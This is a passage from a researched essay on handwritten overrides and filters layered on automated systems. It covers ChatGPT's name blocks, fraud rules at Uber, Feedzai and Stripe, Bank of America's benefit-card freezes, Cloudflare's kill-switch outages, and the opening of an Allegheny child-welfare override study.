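Blocking a whole name to remove a false statement also stops ChatGPT from making true ones, such as that Hood was the whistleblower. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, summed up the reasoning as "there is no false story if there is no discussion of the individual". He objected that OpenAI had defamed him and then erased him.

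OpenAI had a technical reason to use such a coarse filter. A language model's answers can change with small differences in the question, so Zittrain concluded that only a filter of this kind can reliably keep a particular word out. Techdirt called the blocks perhaps the cheapest way to deal with legal threats, but not a sustainable one. A filter that reliably blocks a name also blocks true statements about that person, and OpenAI would have to add a name for every person the model might defame.

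### David Mayer and his namesakes

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name "David Mayer", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The case is an odd one for a list of manual overrides because the mistake apparently came from software, not a person. OpenAI did not explain how the tool worked or whether anyone had to approve its suggestions.

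A filter that compares letters cannot distinguish between people with the same name. Ars Technica estimated that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, a name ChatGPT blocked. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, because the blocked name would have ended the whole answer.

The name David Mayer had already caused trouble for a theatre historian in Manchester, whose travel plans were thwarted and payments frozen because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used it as an alias. The trouble lasted until the historian died in 2023, aged 94, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). OpenAI would not tell the newspaper whether his case was connected to ChatGPT's problem with the name. A watch list can record a date of birth or passport number to tell namesakes apart,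 but a chatbot often has only the name in the text.

The first known public question about "David Mayer" appeared on Reddit on November 26, and OpenAI had lifted the block by December 3. Other entries lasted much longer. Zittrain's students had noticed his at least a year earlier, and a commenter had reported Hood's 18 months earlier. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that both names still triggered an error after the fix. OpenAI regarded only "David Mayer" as a mistake, which may explain the difference, though publicity probably also helped get that block lifted. OpenAI based Zittrain's entry on a spot check of models from around 2023, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone had repeated the check on newer ones. The company told him that the patch was still largely unmodified and that something more refined was on its to-do list.

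Zittrain wants companies to disclose such interventions and an independent body to keep a record of them. He points to Lumen, a database at his own research centre that documents changes to Google Search after legal demands. Lumen does not yet cover privacy requests. These would be difficult to record publicly for chatbots too, because a list of blocked names would draw attention to people who had asked for privacy. A company could still publish the number of entries, the reasons for them and the date of the last review.

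### Cannabis searches in Google Photos

In August 2026, a Reddit user complained that Google Photos returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although the user had photos of cannabis and lived where it was legal. Searches for beer, alcohol and cigarettes worked. Android Authority suspected in *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) that Gemini's safety filters were treating a search of someone's own photos as a request to a chatbot.

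That would explain why the Gemini-powered search failed, but the user said the classic search failed too. Either a word list used by both versions or a fault affecting both would explain this. Google had not replied to Android Authority's questions when the article appeared, so it is unclear, unlike with the primate labels, whether anyone at the company chose these words.

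## Fraud rules on top of machine-learning scores

The people who run payment systems have to keep writing new rules because fraudsters change their methods when a payment fails, whereas a blocked name or picture stays the same. They also have to work out which old rules have stopped helping, which is harder because a declined payment leaves little evidence of whether it was fraudulent.

### Why fraud teams keep rules beside the model

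Fraud models usually get their labels from chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the merchant. Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022) explains that customers may dispute a payment days or weeks after making it. Uber also later collects some payments that failed at first, so its loss figure for any one day can rise or fall for some time. If a new kind of attack begins on March 1 and most of the disputes arrive by March 25, a model retrained that day can learn the pattern, but only after the attack has run for more than three weeks.

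An analyst who notices something odd, such as 20 gift-card orders from one device, can write a rule the same day. In *Mastermind*, Diao and Geracioti (2017) gave three reasons why Uber built a rules engine, a program that stores and runs handwritten rules, although it already used machine learning widely. Fraudsters moved faster than Uber could train a model. In some cases, an expert's rule of thumb was more accurate than the training data. And a small team couldn't build a model for each of the roughly two dozen events it checked, such as sign-ups and logins, so it used models only for the complicated ones.

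Fraud rules cover only what someone has thought of. *SAT-BO* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with the Chinese payment company Ant Group, reports that handwritten rules still predominate in the company's live systems because they run fast and people can understand them. But staff usually add a rule only after a fraud has exposed the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a bank sets transfer limits for three levels of customer, but its experts write no rule for the third level, so a transfer of ten times that level's limit passes every check.

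To shorten the wait for outcomes, Stripe began offering predictions in 2026 of whether a payment will lead to a dispute or a fraud warning from the card network, so that a merchant can refund it first. The refund may prevent the dispute, but it also means the merchant never finds out whether the prediction was right.

### Three actions and two kinds of blocklist rule

*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraud rules work on top of machine-learning scores at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection to banks and merchants. After the model scores a payment, the rules can accept it, decline it, or raise an alert that sends it to an analyst.

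Two kinds of rule work with blocklists. An updater rule adds something to the list, such as a card number or an e-mail address, and a checker rule declines later payments that match the list. Diao and Geracioti describe an updater that rejects a trip request and also adds an entry to the blacklist. The payment company Adyen has one label for rules that add payment details to block lists and another for rules that add them to trust lists, according to its *Custom rules*.

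Suppose a shop has one rule of each kind. Rule A declines a payment when someone has tried more than five cards from one e-mail address within an hour, and adds the address to the blocklist. Rule B declines every payment from an address on the blocklist. In a typical month, Rule A stops 100 payments. Rule B stops another 400, when the same people come back with a single card and nothing else about the payment looks suspicious.

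A manager who compares these counts may conclude that A does little and switch it off. B is still on with the same settings, but its list gets no new addresses. As the fraudsters abandon their old addresses, B stops 250 payments the next month, then 90, then 10. The shop now lets through nearly all 500, although A itself stopped only 100 a month. The manager may then delete B too, because it now matches almost nothing.

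A simple test on past data would miss this, because the records of B stopping 400 payments a month come from a time when A was still adding entries to the list. ARMS, Feedzai's program for pruning rules, therefore tracks which updater rules added each entry. If the program switches off every updater that added an entry, it also cancels the matches that checkers made because of that entry. Entries that analysts added by hand still count.

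Rules can depend on each other even when they don't use a list. Stripe warns merchants that a second rule may work only because the first filters something out, and advises them to keep few enough rules that they can monitor each one separately.

### How a rule loses its precision

Diao and Geracioti reported that most of Uber's rules worked for several weeks, until fraudsters adapted and the rules produced more false positives. The table shows how this might happen with a hypothetical rule that declines orders above $300 from new accounts paying by prepaid card. Precision is the share of declined orders that were fraudulent. Each fraudulent order declined saves the shop $300, and each legitimate order declined costs it $60 in profit.

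| Month | Declined | Fraudulent | Honest | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% | $45,600 |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 50% | $14,400 |
| 3 | 90 | 15 | 75 | 17% | $0 |
| 4 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 6% | –$3,000 |

The fraudsters have learned to keep their orders below $300. Honest customers don't know about the rule, and more of them are spending prepaid cards they received as gifts. The rule breaks even when one in six declined payments is fraudulent, because preventing one $300 loss offsets losing five $60 profits. From the fourth month, the shop would be better off without the rule.

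The shop sees only the "Declined" column. A fall from 200 to 80 could mean the rule has driven the fraudsters away or they have found a way around it.

### Declined payments have no outcome

When a shop declines a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent, because no money moves and there is no charge to dispute. At one of the two merchants Aparício and colleagues studied, the system had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as there were confirmed frauds.

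For every 1,000 confirmed frauds, that merchant had about 14,000 declined payments, and its records don't show how many of those were fraudulent. If nine in ten were, the system stopped 12,600 frauds and turned away 1,400 honest customers. If only one in ten was, it stopped 1,400 frauds and turned away 12,600 honest customers.

A model trained on data that counts every decline as fraud learns to imitate the existing rules, including their mistakes. Its high scores then seem to confirm that the rules were right. Aparício and colleagues called this a dangerous feedback loop and left automatic declines out of the training data.

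Analysts could investigate declined payments, but they have little time. People at the second merchant did verify most declines, though, because its decline rules also raised an alert. A merchant can also let a few matching payments through at random and see which ones lead to chargebacks. If the shop in the example let 5 percent through, it would release ten payments in the first month, eight of them fraudulent, at a cost of about $2,400. By the third month, when the rule has stopped working, it would release only four or five, too few to measure anything.

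A large payment company can spread this cost over many merchants. Stripe shows merchants an estimated false positive rate for each of their block rules, based on experiments across its whole network. The estimate depends on the risk scores of the blocked payments, so if a merchant's rule uses information the model lacks, such as a pattern peculiar to its own customers, the estimate can't show whether that information helped or hurt.

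### Pruning the rules of two online merchants

ARMS searched for rules that a merchant could switch off without losing much protection. Aparício and colleagues tested it on six months of payments, from around 2018, at two online merchants whose systems had been running for years. They divided the data into four three-month folds, each starting one month after the previous one. In each fold, ARMS chose rules using the first month, and the researchers tuned its settings on the second and tested the result on the third.

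The 193 rules can each be on or off, which allows about 10^58 selections. That is too many to test, so ARMS used three shortcuts. Random search switches off rules at random many times and keeps the best selection it finds. Greedy search starts with the rules off and repeatedly turns on whichever one helps most. Genetic search begins with random selections, combines the best of them in pairs, makes small random changes and repeats. At the first merchant, genetic search tested up to 250,000 selections.

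The merchants had different aims. For the first, each selection's score was the average of the share of rules still on and the share of payments sent to analysts, with lower scores better. A selection also had to keep at least 95 percent of the original system's recall, which is the share of confirmed fraud that the system catches. Selections that fell short ranked below all those that met this condition. The condition is looser than catching 95 percent of fraud. For example, if the original system caught 60 percent of fraud, the new selection had to catch only 57 percent.

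At the second merchant, the score weighted raising recall at 95 percent and removing rules at 5 percent. The false positive rate, the share of honest payments that the system stopped or sent to an analyst, was not supposed to rise.

| | First merchant | Second merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 193, unchanged throughout | 77 at the start, 90 at the end |
| Blocklist rules | None | 36 updaters, 3 checkers |
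| Condition | Keep 95% of the old recall | No rise in false positives |
| Rules ARMS could remove | About 50% | About 80% |

The 50 percent figure understates how many rules were redundant at the first merchant, because ARMS left the merchant's decline rules alone. Nobody could tell whether those rules had been right. An appendix gives a slightly higher total of 198 rules, including 79 decline rules. If ARMS removed about half of all the rules, they all came from the other 119, which means it removed roughly four in five of the rules it was allowed to remove.

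Finding them didn't require a sophisticated search method. At the second merchant, random search did about as well as genetic search, while greedy search violated the condition in two of the four folds. At the first merchant, random search almost always beat the original system. This is partly because removing rules itself raises the score, but the selections also had to keep nearly all of the recall, which would have been difficult if most rules had caught fraud that the others missed.

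The results were also fairly stable. At the first merchant, the selection ARMS made using the first month of data scored almost as well in the last month as the selection it made using the fourth month. This seems to conflict with Uber's experience that rules last only several weeks, but Uber may have been describing new rules aimed at particular attacks, whereas many rules at this merchant had probably been redundant for a long time and stayed that way.

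ARMS could also change rule priorities. This helped on artificial data but not at either merchant, perhaps because data scientists had already tuned the priorities by hand.

Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS only on past payments, made when fraudsters faced the full set of rules. A rule that matches nothing may be useless, or it may be deterring the fraud it targets. If a merchant removes it, fraudsters may discover the gap within weeks, and replaying old payments cannot show this. The tests also counted an alert on a fraudulent payment as a success, although the analyst who receives the alert may still approve the payment.

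### Proposed rules at Uber

In the first version of Uber's rules engine, analysts took a year and a half to add 300 rules. After Uber made the tool easier to use, they added 200 in three months, and a change took about a minute to go live instead of an hour.

Project RADAR, which Uber described five years later, automates the search for new rules. It forecasts the normal level of payment losses in each segment of Uber's business and looks for large deviations. Because recent losses haven't settled, it also projects their final amount. It sends only the most serious cases to analysts. A second component looks for combinations of details common among the fraudulent orders and discards those that would also match many good trips. Analysts review the remaining rules, and the action attached to each, before they go live.

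Uber says it requires this approval because a small mistake in a rule could affect thousands of users. For example, the programming language behind the rules engine treated a missing value as less than 1, so a rule to ban everyone whose value was below 1 would also have banned everyone whose data had failed to load. Uber blocked that kind of comparison in its own version of the language. Uber has not said how often analysts reject rules that RADAR proposes, so outsiders can't tell how much the approval step contributes.

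Uber means RADAR's rules to be short-lived. It monitors each one, and broader models and rules eventually cover the same pattern. By 2022, however, the rules engine held thousands of rules. In 2017 Uber added about 15 rules a week. At that pace, removing each rule after six weeks would have left only about 90 in use at any time. Keeping 2,000 rules in use with the same lifetime would require analysts to approve more than 300 new ones every week. RADAR may have sped up the work, and the store may include rules that are switched off or that deal with lasting patterns. But thousands of rules would also be likely if adding one takes a minute and removing one requires somebody to prove that it no longer helps.

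### Backtests and shadow mode at DoorDash and Stripe

At the delivery company DoorDash, fraud rules used to be part of the application's code, and even small changes took days. *Fighting Fraud at Scale* (Jiang and Upadhyaya, 2026) describes the rules engine that replaced this system. The engine runs thousands of active rules and handles around 10,000 requests per second at its peak. Teams can now create, check and release a rule in minutes. DoorDash says the engine cut the time needed to roll out a policy change safely by more than 80 percent.

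A new rule can go through three kinds of test before it applies to everyone:

- A backtest replays old requests and records what the rule would have done.
- In shadow mode, the rule runs on live orders and the software logs its decisions without acting on them.
- In an experiment, different groups of customers get different versions of the rule.

Stripe offers merchants similar tools. Its backtest covers the last six months of payments. A merchant can also apply a rule to a percentage of matching payments, such as 5 percent, and raise the figure later. At 0 percent, the rule runs in shadow mode.

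Backtesting a new block rule works well for payments that went through, because many of their outcomes are now known. Backtesting works badly for an allow rule, which applies to payments the system used to block. Stripe tells merchants that they have "no way of knowing" which of those would have turned out to be fraudulent, and suggests reading through the list instead.

Shadow mode avoids the missing-outcome problem for a new block rule, at least for payments that no other rule stops. Those payments go through, and chargebacks show which of them the rule should have caught, but the chargebacks take weeks to arrive. A team that releases a rule after a few minutes in shadow mode knows how many orders the rule would have blocked and whether it overlaps with other rules, but not how many of those orders came from honest customers. That may be a reasonable risk during an attack, but such short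 tests mostly catch rules that are far too broad, so someone has to check the rule's precision a month later.

Releasing rules quickly also spreads mistakes quickly, as Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 showed on a much larger scale. DoorDash limits the damage by releasing rules gradually, restricting them to particular groups of users and keeping them reversible. Jiang and Upadhyaya say much less about retiring old rules than about releasing new ones.

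Stripe puts more pressure on merchants to clean up their rules. It limits each merchant to 200 transaction rules, about as many as the first merchant in the ARMS study had. Stripe advises removing a rule that no longer matches any payments, and changing a block rule if it blocks less and less while fraud stays level or rises. The invented rule above fits the second case, since its declines fell as the fraudsters moved to smaller orders.

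The cap on rules doesn't limit the number of blocked customers, because a single rule can refer to a list of up to 50,000 items, according to Stripe's *Lists*. Entries on Stripe's default allowlists for cards and bank accounts last at most 30 days, because a forgotten entry could let a fraudster bypass every other control. Stripe mentions no such maximum for blocklists. Merchants can set an expiry date for some types of entry, but a customer whose card is added by mistake may stay blocked indefinitely.

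When fraudsters test stolen card numbers in bulk, a merchant may block every card that shares the same first six digits, which usually means all cards of one type from one bank. This also stops honest customers from paying with those cards until the merchant narrows the block. Stripe describes the block as a temporary measure that gives the bank time to fix the problem, and recommends later replacing it with a narrower rule that also uses the risk score.

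### How much people review, and how many honest customers get declined

The *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* from the Merchant Risk Council, an industry association, includes survey figures on manual review reported by merchants' own fraud staff. On average, merchants screened 21 percent of online orders by hand, down from 25 percent in 2024. The Council's members screened only 8 percent. Reviewers approved most of the orders they checked and declined 18 percent.

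That 18 percent isn't quite an overturn rate, because the survey doesn't cover what the software would have done with those orders. Multiplying the two averages suggests that reviewers declined roughly 4 percent of all orders. Merchants said they rejected 5.2 percent in total on suspicion of fraud, so reviewers may have made most of the rejections. The 4 percent is only a rough estimate, because multiplying averages from different merchants doesn't give an exact result.

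Figures for wrongly declined payments are much less reliable. Few merchants can measure their false positive rate, for the reasons given above. In the same survey, 65 percent of respondents put theirs between 2 and 10 percent of orders. The upper half of that range is higher than the average share of orders that merchants rejected for any reason, so some respondents may have given a share of rejected orders instead, or guessed.

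Stripe's *How we built it*, from around 2023, gives a far lower figure, reporting that Stripe's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. It also reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and the system would wrongly block about 1,000 honest payments. Even if it caught every fraud, half of the payments it blocked would be honest. If it caught half of the frauds, two-thirds of the blocked payments would be honest. In October 2026, Stripe's *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing* reported that false positives had halved in three years. If they started from 0.1 percent, the system now wrongly blocks about one honest payment in 2,000.

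Merchants in the survey also said that 3.5 percent of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent, 35 times Stripe's figure. The European Central Bank put fraud at 0.028 percent of the value of card payments in 2021. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it includes payments in shops, where fraud is rarer, and covers the value of payments instead of their number, but it still makes the survey's percentages look high. The merchants who answered may have unusual problems with fraud, or their estimates may be poor.

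The study *Declined card transactions* found from payment records that 10 percent of domestic online card payments in the European Economic Area and the UK failed, as did 18 percent of cross-border ones. These figures include failures from every cause, such as empty accounts, technical faults and suspected fraud. The rate of wrongful fraud declines must therefore be well below these numbers, but the published figures don't show how far below.

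### Frozen benefit cards at Bank of America

A fraud rule that freezes an account can leave someone without money for food or rent, while a wrongly declined order is usually a nuisance. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described such a freeze in a July 2022 order against Bank of America.

Bank of America had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. Unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, and so did cardholders' reports of stolen money. According to the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A.*, the bank stopped investigating these reports properly from autumn 2020 until mid-2021 and relied only on an automated filter. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) found that the filter's result alone was enough for the bank to reject a report and freeze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the rest of their benefits.

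Bank of America's fraud filter consisted of "a simple set of flags" and harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The bank also applied the filter retroactively and denied some reports that its staff had already investigated and paid. In those cases, an automated rule overrode a human decision that had used more information.

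Cardholders needed a person to reverse the freeze, but the CFPB alleged that the bank had too few call-centre agents and kept callers on hold for a long time, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* reported. The phone line was in effect the review queue, and cardholders' money stayed frozen while they waited.

The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank*. It had to compensate cardholders and pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to a second regulator. A spokesperson told PYMNTS that the states had hired the bank and had responsibility for the program.

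The CFPB faulted other banks for similar mistakes. It alleged that a Minneapolis-based bank widened its criteria for freezing benefit cards in the summer of 2020 and inappropriately froze tens of thousands of accounts, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*. That bank also settled without admitting or denying the claims. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo froze more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged a deposit as potentially fraudulent. Some customers couldn't use their money for weeks, even though the bank suspected only a single deposit, according to the CFPB's *What's ahead for Wells Fargo and its customers*.

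## Cloudflare's kill switch and the outage of December 2025

On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare used a kill switch to turn off some test rules, and for 25 minutes many websites that rely on the company showed visitors only an error. Cloudflare runs servers in hundreds of cities to deliver web pages quickly and block attacks. Traffic between websites and their visitors passes through these servers, so a fault in them can take down thousands of unrelated sites.

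### What the firewall rules and bot scores decide

When someone opens a page on a customer's site, a Cloudflare server receives the request first and checks it against a list of firewall rules. Each rule has a filter, which picks out certain requests, and an action to take on them. Typical actions are "block", "log" and "skip", according to Cloudflare's report on the December outage (2025). Another action, "execute", makes the server run a second list of rules.

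Cloudflare also has a learned system that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program sent it. Customers write rules that use the score, much as Stripe's merchants do with fraud scores. The model looks at traits of the request, known as features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the company sends a new version of this file to all its servers every few minutes because bot operators change their methods quickly.

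Firewall rules can be just as urgent. On December 3, 2025, a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, became public. Amazon saw Chinese state hackers exploiting it within hours, according to Techzine's *React2Shell exploited hours after discovery* (2025). Site owners had to update their own software, but Cloudflare could block the attack for them in the meantime. It had released rules to do so at 5 p.m. GMT on December 2, according to a separate post by Cloudflare (2025).

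Such rules travel through the same system as the settings customers change themselves. In 2019, 99 percent of changes reached every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). New versions of Cloudflare's software took hours or days because they went first to employees, then to a few non-paying customers, and only later to everyone else.

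### December 5, step by step

The firewall holds the content of each request in memory while checking it, and until that day it held at most 128 kilobytes per request. Next.js, a widely used framework built on React, accepts requests of up to 1 megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match, using its gradual release system.

During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds rather than in stages.

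The tool depended on an "execute" rule that ran a list of test rules, and staff applied the kill switch to that rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the kill switch in earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule.

The kill switch worked at first, and the servers skipped the test rules. Normally, when an "execute" rule runs, the software creates a record for the results of the second list, and a later step fills it in. This time the servers had skipped the rule, so there was no record. The later step checked only that the rule's type was "execute", tried to fill in the missing record, and crashed. The visitor got an error instead of the page.

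The mistake had been in the code for many years but did no harm until someone turned off an "execute" rule. It affected only customers who still used an older version of Cloudflare's software and had Cloudflare's standard package of firewall rules. The newer version kept working because it was written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change goes out and the first errors appear |
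| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts go off and Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers revert the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic flows normally again |

The change took about a minute to spread and another minute to undo. People spent most of the outage, the 21 minutes from 08:50 to 09:11, finding the cause and acting on it. Cloudflare later said that its own security controls had kept some staff from the tools they needed.

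Cloudflare said the affected customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web (HTTP) traffic it serves. Two weeks later it said 28 percent of the applications behind its network were affected. These are different measures, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

### The outage of November 18

Seventeen days earlier, the feature file for the bot model had caused a longer outage. After engineers changed the permissions on a database, the query that builds the file began to return many features more than once. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software on the servers had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Prince writes that the file had doubled in size, but the increase must have been larger, because about 120 features would have been within the limit.

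Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on a part that had received the change and sometimes on one that hadn't, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down too. The gradual rollout made the cause harder to find and didn't limit the outage, because the corrupted file went to every server at once.

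Customers on the older software saw no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, whether or not it came from a bot. Customers' rules for blocking bots still worked as written, so they would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

People ended the outage by stopping the automatic updates and inserting an earlier version of the file by hand. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors at 11:28, and the last services recovered at 17:06. *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published in December, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match Prince's timeline.

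In both outages, a change meant to improve security reached the whole network within seconds, and software crashed because its programmers had assumed that the data it received would always be valid. Cloudflare did not first test either the automatic file update in November or the deliberate override in December on a small part of the network. One of the remedies Prince announced in November was to create more global kill switches.

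Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer, warns in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) against reading too much into two outages so close together. If 12 plane crashes a year happen at random, the chance of exactly one in each month is 12!/12^12, or about 1 in 18,600, so clusters are normal. But this calculation assumes that the events are independent, and Cloudflare's two outages shared a weakness that the company had identified after the first and had not fixed by the second.

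### Speed against testing

The December outage blocked about as much traffic as a complete shutdown of seven minutes would have (0.28 × 25 minutes). If the change had gone to 1 percent of the servers first and monitoring had reverted it after five minutes, the loss would have equalled a complete shutdown of less than one second (0.01 × 0.28 × 5 minutes). Five minutes is plausible because the real alerts went off within three, although errors on 1 percent of the servers are easier to miss.

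If Cloudflare releases a new blocking rule in five stages, ten minutes apart, the last customers get it 40 minutes after the first. That delay would hardly have mattered for the React rules, which Cloudflare released the day before the flaw became public, but it could matter a great deal during an attack. Turning off the test tool was not urgent. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but "rarely necessary".

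Kill switches are the hardest case for staged rollout. When a faulty rule is already taking down the whole network, waiting 40 minutes to turn it off everywhere would do more harm than almost any fault the switch might cause. It makes sense to keep an instant channel for such emergencies and release all other changes in stages.

Cloudflare promised something similar in 2019, after a badly written firewall rule used up its servers' processing power. At one point the company lost 80 percent of its traffic. The rule was in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's equivalent of shadow mode for fraud rules, but the servers still had to run it. Staff had followed the written procedure that time too, which let them release even routine rules worldwide at once. Graham-Cumming announced that rules would now go out in stages, except during active attacks. That promise covered firewall rules, and six years later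 Cloudflare was still releasing feature files and kill switches worldwide at once.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, Gergely attributes several other large outages, including Meta's seven-hour failure in 2021, to instant global changes. But staged release of settings takes months to build and slows down every later change, so Gergely thinks it makes little sense for small companies whose products still change quickly.

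### The "Fail Small" plan

On December 19, 2025, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a plan that took priority over all its other work. The largest part was to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. Each team decides in advance which measurements would show that a release is going wrong. The release system checks these at every stage and reverts the change if they get worse.

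Cloudflare also wanted emergency access that works during a failure. It protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage can lock out the people trying to fix the problem. During a 2019 outage, someone proposed at 14:02 that they turn off the firewall worldwide, but staff couldn't log in to the control panel and didn't turn it off until 14:07. Some had lost their access because they used the panel too rarely. Traffic was back to normal within two minutes of the shutdown.

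Customers can lose access to their controls in the same way. During the November outage, many couldn't log in to the dashboard where they change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. A customer whose bot rules were blocking real visitors might have had no way to turn the rules off.

Under the third part of the plan, a server that receives data it can't use should keep the last version that worked. If there isn't one, the designers have to choose a default, as they do for a review queue. The server can "fail open" and let traffic through unchecked, or "fail closed" and block it. For the bot model, Cloudflare chose to fail open, which lets in some bots but keeps its customers' sites running.

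Cloudflare aimed to reach its main goals by the end of March 2026. It finished in April, according to its *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes and releases them in stages. It can handle both the kind of file that failed in November and the kind of setting that failed in December. Cloudflare says its internal changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly. It doesn't list the exceptions or say whether emergency use of a kill switch is one of them.

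Cloudflare also gave staff backup logins for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised emergency procedures in a drill on April 7. The company wrote down its coding standards, and AI reviewers now check all its code against them. Cloudflare says these standards would have stopped both faulty pieces of code before release.

### What later incidents tested

Part of the plan caused another outage before the work was complete. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic for them. Staff used to remove these blocks by hand when a customer asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how Cloudflare replaced this manual step with an automatic clean-up program to make removals safer. The program was supposed to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion,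 but its request left out a value, so the database returned every block and the program began deleting them all.

An engineer shut the program down after 50 minutes. Because it worked through the list gradually, it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks by then, but the services that used those blocks were unreachable. Repairs took hours because Cloudflare's new system for restoring an earlier state was not yet in use. Tuber and Trumic wrote that the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes from the first withdrawals to the last repair. They proposed a circuit breaker that would halt any unusually fast or broad series of deletions.

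No comparable failure appears to have tested the finished system. As of late October 2026, Cloudflare's list of posts about outages included none about its own outages after February. The same list has four incidents on its network between June and September 2025. The drop is encouraging, though Cloudflare chooses which incidents to write about. Half a year without a very large failure is weaker evidence, because before November 2025 Cloudflare had gone more than six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic.

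On November 25, 2026, a smaller problem delayed updates to customers' custom firewall lists and some of their blocking rules, according to a status notice copied in outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026). The notice did not include a cause. During such a delay, a customer under attack can add a blocklist entry, but it won't block anything until the update takes effect.

### Why engineers still want kill switches

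Hochstein remains "a huge fan of killswitches" because complex systems will always do things their designers didn't expect, and operators can respond better when they have more ways to change a running system. But every feature that makes a system more reliable also makes it more complicated, which creates new ways to fail. Hochstein (2026) makes the same point about the clean-up program in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, and adds that known risks remain until the repair is built.

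Such controls can also end disruptions, as one did in May 2026. At about 19:30 UTC on May 5, the registry that runs Germany's .de addresses began publishing faulty digital signatures, which computers use to check that address information is genuine. Cloudflare's public address lookup service had to reject the information, so a growing number of .de sites became unreachable for its users. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) recounts how staff used an existing override rule to skip the signature check for .de. This ended the disruption for the service's users at 22:17.

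While the override was in place, attackers could have sent users forged addresses for .de sites. Cloudflare accepted that risk because the fault was public and every service that checked signatures had the same problem. Neuteboom and colleagues describe the measure as temporary but don't say when the check resumed. If staff forgot to remove such an override, .de sites would stay unprotected and no error message would appear.

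The December outage therefore supports testing kill switches more than removing them. Staff rarely use these switches, so mistakes in the code behind them can go unnoticed for years, and stop controls for AI agents may have the same problem. Cloudflare could have tested its switch on a few servers by applying it to one harmless rule for each of the four actions the company names. The test on an "execute" rule would probably have revealed the bug. The company says its April drill prepared staff to use the emergency logins, but it has not described a similar exercise for the switches.

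## How well people override recommendations in child welfare, retail and bail

Cloudflare's alerts went off within three minutes of a bad change, but it is usually much harder to tell whether a person was wrong to reject a recommendation. Even Meta's overturn rates show only how often a second reviewer disagreed with the first decision. Researchers have measured the quality of overrides in three places where people could reject software's recommendations: a child-welfare hotline, a car-parts retailer and a bail court.

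### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home, and another the chance of a further call to the hotline. Both use county records on the family, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records. The worker sees one score, the highest that any child in the report received from either model.

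Workers could disregard most scores. But if a child's removal score was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some facts about families. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, since it would be unethical to deliberately show workers false scores about children in possible danger. They recalculated the score that each report should have had, then compared reports that had the same displayed score but different correct scores. A worker who simply followed the displayed score would have treated these reports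 alike.

The researchers left out reports without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports, with these results after the launch:

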